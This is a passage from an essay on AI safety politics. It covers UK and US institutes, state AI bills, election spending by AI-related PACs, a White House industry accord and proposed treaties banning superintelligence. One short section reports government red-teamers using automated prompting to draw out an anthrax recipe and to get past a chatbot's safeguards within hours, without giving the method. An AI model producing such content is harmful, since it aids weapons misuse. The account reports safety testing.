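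The record of Tallinn's fund is more mixed. On the fund's published list, the largest recommendation went to the AI Futures Project, whose leader Kokotajlo signed the call for a prohibition, and the third largest went to MIRI. Together they account for nearly 11 per cent of the money recommended. No PauseAI organisation is on the list, nor is ControlAI or Stop AI, but they may not have applied, and the list covers most of the grants, not all. If Tallinn's recommenders did turn protest groups away, it can't have been for their demands alone, because MIRI's demand is at least as radical as PauseAI's. The recommenders may prefer people who write books and forecasts to people who organise demonstrations.

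Coefficient's grants also don't show what their recipients want. An alignment researcher can take its money and still believe that frontier development should stop, as some signatories of the call for a prohibition do. The grant pays for her experiments, but she may have to find other funding to campaign for a ban.

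## How established organisations influence governments

Only a government can force a company to do something it doesn't want to do. Established safety organisations influence governments mostly by supplying what officials lack: people who understand the technology, tests of new models, summaries of the science and wording for laws. Since 2025, safety donors and AI companies have also spent heavily on American elections.

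### Staff

Most congressional offices have a few overworked policy staff, few of whom have ever trained an AI model. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, recruits people with relevant knowledge and pays them to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A congressional office gets an expert it couldn't otherwise afford. The fellow briefs members, suggests questions for hearings and comments on bills, and may later get a permanent job in government.

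When Brendan Bordelon described Horizon's fellowship programme in Politico in October 2023, critics complained that a billionaire's foundation was steering Congress's attention towards the risk of extinction and away from the harm AI already does. Horizon responds that fellows work for the office that hosts them. But a fellow who decides which risks go into a senator's briefing has some influence, even if the senator can ignore the advice and no donor ever gives an instruction.

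Governments have also hired safety researchers directly. In 2024 the US Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the center's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

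Rishi Sunak founded what is now Britain's AI Security Institute in 2023, when he was prime minister. It has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money, according to the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Geoffrey Irving, who later proposed that one company try a limited pause, joined from Google DeepMind to direct the institute's research. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

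The clearest sign of what such people can achieve came two months later. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. It said it was "highly uncertain" about this, but that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The next day Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

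He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he wants humans to stay in control of AI systems, companies to report incidents, and independent experts to judge how well companies manage the risks. He expects the institute to propose technical standards for other countries to discuss. Safety researchers inside government had helped to set a prime minister's agenda, which few campaigners have done.

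The letter was one of several influences on Burnham. A cyberattack had just forced Britain's benefits ministry to take some services offline, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the institute wrote to him. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised". So far Burnham has produced principles and a timetable, but no company has a new legal duty.

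### Model evaluations

The institute mainly tests AI models. A company gives it a new model, often before release, and its researchers try to make the model do something dangerous. In one exercise they sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for making anthrax at home. In another they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The researchers tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix the problems and reports back. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

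This gives the company free advice from people who can draw on secret intelligence about weapons, and it lets the government learn what a model can do without relying on the company's own account. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public for fear that hackers would misuse it, the institute was the only non-American government body with access. It published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. Without them, outsiders would have had to trust much of Anthropic's own description of the model.

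But the institute cannot approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, and companies can stop cooperating. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models and that the White House had asked them to. If those reports are right, the institute's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

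On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. She also asked how confident the government was in the tests companies run before release.

### The price of access

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse gained a following online in 2023 with angry, personal posts about people who were building a technology that might kill everyone. She then spent a year as the institute's digital communications officer. According to Shapira, who interviewed her after she left, she had to hold back her opinions in public while she was a civil servant. She is now independent, and by autumn 2026 she was writing about what it would mean to ban recursive self-improvement.

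The wording about holding back comes from Shapira, who wants AI stopped, and the story of an official who leaves in order to speak helps his case. British civil servants in every department accept limits on what they say about politics, and Hastings-Woodhouse ran communications rather than tests. But the limits matter more than usual here, because the people who know most about unreleased models work either for a company that vets what they publish or for a government that expects discretion. Coxon could repeat what his colleagues said in private only after he resigned.

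Speaking freely hasn't obviously made her a radical. Her interview with Shapira publicised PauseAI UK's march in London on 21 November, but a section of the episode notes is titled "Build the Speed Dial, Not the Pause Button", an idea closer to what Amodei wants than to what PauseAI wants.

Access to government has drawbacks for institutions as well as individuals. Sunak had promised that the UK's AI Safety Institute would study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to stop working on bias and freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who feared that a whole range of harms would now go unaddressed. People who worry mainly about extinction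 lost little and may even have gained, since the institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. But a future minister could narrow its work again in a way they like less.

### Expert reports

Safety researchers also influence governments by summarising what scientists know. The most important example is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Thirty countries agreed to support it at the summit Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned the report and its AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat, according to DSIT, the country's technology department. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full report came out shortly before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

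Experts from many countries and disciplines contribute evidence to the report and argue over its wording. The report describes what AI can do, what could go wrong and where researchers disagree, but makes no policy recommendations. Governments that agree on little else can therefore accept it, much as governments with opposing energy policies can accept a summary of climate science. Bengio leaves his own demands for a pause and a prohibition out of the report.

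The effect of an expert report on governments is hard to measure. The House of Lords Library notes that successive British governments have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI, and that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as one "taken seriously by many experts". A minister can say that without taking a view on whether the experts are right. An expert report is probably most useful for making it safe for officials to mention a fear that once sounded eccentric, though they can still decide to do nothing about it.

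### From SB 1047 to SB 53

American states have passed laws that address some of these fears. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea and helps write the text. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI.

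The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

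OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Many opponents argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. They also worried about the bill's effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the original developer can't shut down other people's copies. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies.

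Anthropic at first asked for changes to SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

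Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics that included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on their work. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
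| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Encode sponsored the weaker bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it outright before the final vote. Frontier companies could accept this bill more easily because the leading ones already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They now had to keep publishing them, and could be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own rules.

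Under SB 53, developers can still change their frameworks, but they must publish and explain any important changes. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause, as long as it did so openly. SB 1047 wouldn't have forced Anthropic to keep that promise either, but unlike SB 53, it would have required a developer to hold back its next model if it judged the model unreasonably dangerous, whatever its rivals were doing.

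Moderates can fairly reply that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators have since taken up the subject in SB 315. Each state that adopts similar rules makes it harder for companies to argue that the duties are unworkable, but this doesn't show that companies will later accept stronger ones.

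### Spending on the 2026 elections

A federal statute could replace these laws, so both sides had a reason to spend money on Congress. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs) that began work in August 2025, wants a single light federal framework instead of state rules. Its super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they stay formally independent of candidates. The network's largest named donors are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

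Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. It supports candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to the other side (Birnbaum, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*).

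The table combines federal filings and other fundraising figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* with the results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
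| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| New York's 12th district primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for him |
| Outcome there | Bores lost | Bores lost |

Leading the Future's success rate is 85 per cent and Public First's is 59 per cent, but these figures are weak evidence of which group changed more results, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Both groups also ran advertisements that had nothing to do with AI. One, described in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman, for standing up to the pharmaceutical industry. A candidate who wins on such a message owes the donor some goodwill, but the win doesn't show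 what voters think about AI law.

The New York primary was a better test because Bores had written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far behind in a crowded field. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped him. He lost in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Other factors also affect a primary, but this was an expensive defeat for the safety donors in the race where the two sides differed most clearly.

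It also cost the winners future donations. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named, said he wouldn't give again. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. They had no say over how he spent his own money, so his withdrawal is good evidence that the kind of pressure Wiblin wants from inside AI companies can work.

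In November, voters elected Wiener to the House of Representatives, along with Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both and gave $3 million to a committee that backed Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Leading the Future spent over $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points.

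Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, found that the two networks had by then largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. The Intercept analysed federal records and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Democrats won widely that day, often by attacking technology companies over data centres and electricity bills, so safety donors deserve little credit for the result.

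Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement. The Leading the Future network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in his campaign for governor of Florida. He won, but publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

Public First has also not been fully open about its funding. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April that Anthropic had barred the group from using its $20 million donation to influence federal elections. Neither organisation had disclosed this restriction while newspapers were reporting the opposite, and Transformer thought the confusion had made Public First look stronger than it was. If Anthropic attached the same condition to its later gifts, other donors must have paid for the election advertisements, and the public doesn't know who many of them are.

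### What Washington has agreed to

By late September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower development, conditions in Washington favoured the safety community more than ever before. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with technology executives at the White House.

In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI promised four layers of control (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor and the board will each review the company's work. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

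The accord's outside auditors and common standards resemble part of what Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, but the accord does not require slower development or cooperation with other countries. It includes the outside audits that Wiener had to give up in SB 53, but sets no penalty for a company that fails one. Trump called the promises "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The vice president also argued for working with companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

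On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. This means the government now describes any chatbot with the term the safety community uses for the technology it fears most.

Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal policy and is due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord, and noted that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

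In July Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a stronger measure in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would apply most of the California and New York rules nationally and add a power to order an emergency shutdown. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* calls it a real attempt but objects that it would permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules and would give enforcement to a new Commerce Department official instead of the federal centre that tests models. If that official chose to do nothing, nobody else could act. Mowshowitz had not yet read the whole bill.

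He was happier with the AI Kill Switch Act, a 15-page bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that leaves state laws alone. It would require large companies to be able to cut off a dangerous model. A frontier company could easily afford the largest fine, about $20 million a day, so he thinks the bill is valuable because it would let a court order the shutdown.

In September John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was helping to draft a bipartisan bill for the riskiest AI models. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against hasty rules that might help China, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. After the elections, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A bill also needs the signature of a president who doesn't want it, or enough votes to override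 his veto. Opponents have to win at only one of these stages, so a group needs less influence to stop a law than to pass one.

Established organisations have therefore had the most success where one official can act alone, or where companies were already doing what the law requires. The accord is weaker than SB 53, which was weaker than SB 1047, although the evidence of danger grew over those two years.

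### Whether this is capture

Critics say the people who are supposed to control AI companies have become too close to them. Sunak, who told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", is now a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had been the driving force behind the Bletchley summit and had made many decisions that affected the industry.

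Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that invests in advanced research. Onwurah told the minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether any conflict would be serious enough to require a change of job, or whether the government thought Clifford could always leave the room.

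Companies can also shape the rules before a minister proposes them. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute published advice for a planned British AI law. Its main authors included academics from Oxford and Cambridge. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* lists people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Centre for the Governance of AI among those who helped. The advice was not to create a new AI regulator or turn the AI Safety Institute into one. There are respectable reasons for this, since a scientific body may learn more from companies that don't fear punishment. But two years later the British officials who know most about dangerous models still have no power over them, which is convenient for the companies whose staff helped with the advice.

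Other critics think donors have captured government. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, says a "Doomer Industrial Complex" uses fear to win regulation. People who share his view see donor-funded congressional fellows as part of it. One version of this charge is that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors. SB 53 is a poor example of this, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, though Anthropic may still gain from a law that makes its rivals do what it already does.

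The best evidence against both charges is what the people under suspicion have done. Britain's institute has published serious weaknesses in Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, and its letter to Burnham was bad news for every frontier company. OpenAI's president and one of its investors have spent heavily to defeat the safety organisations' allies, which would be odd if those organisations were a front for the industry. Governments also cannot easily avoid hiring from companies and donor-funded groups, because hardly anyone else has the experience. Officials who had never worked near a frontier model would depend even more on what the companies told them.

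This reply answers a charge of corruption better than a charge of dependence. The institute must ask for each model it tests, and its staff know that a company can refuse next time, which puts pressure on them even without bribery. By September 2026, two companies had reportedly refused. Parliament could remove that pressure by giving the institute a legal right to test frontier models, as the European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission. Moderates could support this without wanting development to stop, and companies would find it harder to call this impractical than a ban, because they have voluntarily handed over models for years.

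## How campaigners for a pause or ban reach politicians

A ban on superintelligence would require far more government action than a legal right to test models. The government would have to stop its own companies from training better systems, let foreign inspectors check that they had stopped, and decide how to respond to a country that kept training them. Radicals have written detailed proposals for a ban and have begun to find politicians who support at least part of them.

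### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), borrowing much of its structure from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, had co-written an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on some of the same agreements.

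Under Article I of MIRI's draft, each country promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone within its borders build it. Nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence, so countries must also prevent work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would struggle to prove that an unfinished system could do this, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

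Article III puts the United States and China in charge, through an Executive Council that other powers could join later. Either can veto a decision, so neither could permanently loosen the limits without the other's consent. A technical body does the daily work. If waiting would be dangerous, its director can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

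Article IV sets the limits. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Forbidden |

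The upper limit on training computation is a hundredth of the amount at which California's SB 1047 would have applied, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. People could keep using those models but couldn't retrain them heavily. The drafters would rather limit what a system can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

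Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country must gather every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into sites it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners can keep their chips and go on running existing models while inspectors watch. The inspectors can measure how much power a site draws or rerun the work its operator reports. They can also insist on slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they can't tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch those chips off. Other inspectors track new chips from the factory. That looks feasible because the industry depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them.

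A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could escape monitoring, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. The limits become less effective over time because researchers keep finding better training methods. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continues, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce as capable a model as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does now, and someone evading the limits could complete it in about a week.

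Article VIII therefore restricts research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but not work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Under Article IX, governments track the researchers through interviews, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could probably track them, but doing so would be an extraordinary intrusion into civilian science. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say they see no way to avoid it here.

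If a country broke the agreement or tried to build superintelligence outside it, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or an attack. Gathering chips in known places would also make them easier to disable. This is a diplomatic version of what Yudkowsky proposed in *Time*.

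The restrictions might last for decades. Before lifting them, governments would look for years of success in alignment research and expert agreement that the methods work. The drafters accept that the United States would give up its lead and that no government yet wants such a treaty, so they also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

One of their assumptions may be out of date. They would let companies keep running existing models because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to advance AI research very much. They warn that once a model can substantially automate that research, inspectors must also monitor what people use it for, which is harder and more invasive. METR estimates that Anthropic's own AI accounts for most of the company's recent acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, the treaty may already need those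 harder inspections.

### A treaty for everyone, or a narrower ban

PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. The version it proposed in October 2024 would forbid anyone to train general AI more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety (PauseAI, 2024). A model would count as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would approve large training runs and the release of models. The treaty would allow even a safe superintelligence only under strong democratic control, and would ban superintelligence permanently if alignment proves impossible. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had replaced GPT-4 in its headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

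PauseAI's computing limit is ten times as high as MIRI's, but its test of ability could make its proposal stricter in practice, since better methods let companies surpass GPT-4 with less computing. MIRI would restrict research into new training methods from the start, whereas PauseAI only suggests considering limits on their publication in the future. PauseAI also says that individual countries can and should pause now, although it doesn't expect them to hold back for long if others carry on.

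A newer demand is to ban only recursive self-improvement. Shapira lists a *New York Times* column by Ezra Klein calling for this on 20 September 2026, and a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen taking up the question two days later. On 29 September Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, put forward a wide-ranging AI bill that would temporarily ban "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

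This should appeal to gradualists, whose plan needs time between one generation of AI and the next. Legislators could also leave today's products alone and wouldn't have to choose a computing limit that better methods would soon make obsolete. But they would need a definition, and Anthropic's, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), requires a system that designs and develops its successor "fully autonomously". A law using those words would hardly affect a company whose staff still direct the research.

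A law against using AI to help build AI would have the opposite fault, because it would stop much of what frontier companies do every day. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) mentions Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. He also asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A court would have to ask the same thing to decide whether the law covers a case where Claude writes the code that trains a different model and an engineer checks it.

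Dean Ball, who criticised the Statement on Superintelligence, has since joined OpenAI. Writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. He objects that campaigners now treat any use of AI to improve AI as sinister, although researchers have done it for years, and he fears a broad ban would block progress in fields such as biomedicine. The narrow ban he accepts might pass more easily than anything else radicals want, but it would still let human researchers build superintelligence with AI's help, which MIRI wants to prevent.

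### ControlAI in Westminster

In December 2024 ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians, most of whom it had no connection with. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction and invite the politician to sign a public statement. The group also gives the public tools for writing to politicians and journalists. The latest count, from the forum article *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, is 125 supporters on 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

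The signatures came from just over 160 meetings, so a large share of the people who agreed to talk seem to have signed. Politicians who accept such an invitation are probably more worried than those who ignore it. The roughly 46 MPs who signed make up only 7 per cent of the House of Commons. According to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, the campaign had passed 100 names in December 2025, so it gained about eight a month in its first year and five a month afterwards.

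ControlAI may have reached the most receptive people first, but it was also expanding abroad. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. He credits the group's work with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Tegmark and MIRI's Malo Bourgon gave evidence. These are the group's own figures, and nobody can say whether the debates would have happened anyway.

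The *Campaign Statement* that ControlAI's British supporters signed says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it doesn't ask for a ban. A Labour MP who signs it is asking for something the party promised in 2024. ControlAI's Canadian statement, as described in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, is much stronger and calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, as does ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany.

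Some British supporters would go further than the text they signed. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues for prohibition in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank. Browne (2026) thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree on it, because no state gains if anyone builds an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. His argument is strong if a government shares his view of the danger, but a government that believes its own companies could control superintelligence has an interest in building it first.

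ControlAI also wrote a bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the group's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. It is a private member's bill. These very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI says on its website that it advised on a 2026 amendment that would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported the amendment, far fewer than signed the statement, though a single emergency power is a much more specific proposal to endorse.

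The government has not adopted the campaign's position. Officials argued that existing rules already cover AI, according to Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI*, and Labour had not introduced the regulation it promised. Burnham's warning in November was closer to what ControlAI tells MPs, but it followed a letter from the government's own scientists and did not commit him to a ban.

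### Where Sanders and Bannon disagree

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, came to the issue of superintelligence through older concerns. In November 2025 he was worried about robot soldiers, teenagers who rely on AI for companionship, and billionaires who would keep the profits, and he wanted to break up companies like OpenAI, as Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) reports. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who had fought his policies for a decade was surprised to share nearly all of his fears, but complained that Sanders had called on Congress to act without saying how.

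In September 2026 Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, together with Greg Casar, the Texas congressman whom Yudkowsky and Soares's book had reportedly convinced. Sanders also hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met later that month. Because the ban would be permanent, the bill is more radical than the Statement on Superintelligence or even MIRI's treaty, both of which would allow superintelligence once people could build it safely.

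He promoted the ban on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches in Washington that the Future of Life Institute organised for nearly 300 people. Trump's former chief strategist, Steve Bannon, spoke right after him. Both attacked the men who run AI companies and had reasons to distrust them that had little to do with alignment. "We're not doomers," Bannon told the audience, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

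Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wants an agreement with it, while Bannon wants to restrict exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and send home every Chinese national working in an American AI laboratory. His policy would be very hard to combine with a treaty like MIRI's, which would have Chinese inspectors approve training runs inside American data centres. Bannon signed the call for a prohibition in 2025, but his speech shows that signing it committed him to little on how to enforce one.

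Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about who should act. Sanders wants Congress to legislate, while Bannon would rather Trump used his executive powers, because he expects legislation to be complicated and slow (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Bannon is probably right that legislation would be slow, but his approach depends on a president who had just dismissed the warnings about AI in a post as a "SICK conspiracy" (The Daily Beast, *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*).

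### Allies with other worries

Many people at the Assembly had come because of concerns other than human extinction. The speakers included Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, who lead large American unions, and the organisers had also invited religious leaders and campaigners for children's safety. In March, the institute published 33 "pro-human" principles, which include keeping humans in charge of AI, protecting their liberty and holding companies accountable for the harm they do. A teacher who thinks chatbots are bad for her pupils can support all of these without having an opinion about misaligned superintelligence.

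MIRI is counting on such allies. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also slow mass unemployment and the misuse of AI, so people could support it even if they don't fear an AI takeover. PauseAI goes further and recommends measures that other groups already want. It wants to ban companies from training AI on copyrighted work and make them liable for crimes that people commit with their systems, partly because both would slow development.

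But a government can often satisfy these allies without stopping AI development. In the week of the Assembly, the House of Representatives planned to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to protect households from higher electricity prices near new data centres. If it works, households will avoid those higher prices and companies will still get the data centres they need to train larger models. A minimum age for chatbots would likewise help worried parents without affecting the development of superintelligence. MIRI's treaty might do less for workers than they hope, since it would let companies keep using current AI and explicitly permits research on industrial automation.

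The alliance has also drawn criticism from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of allying with the "fascist right", because the speakers also included an organiser of the rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The outlet is small and very hostile, but union members who dislike Bannon may well have similar objections.

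### Attention, signatures, bills and law

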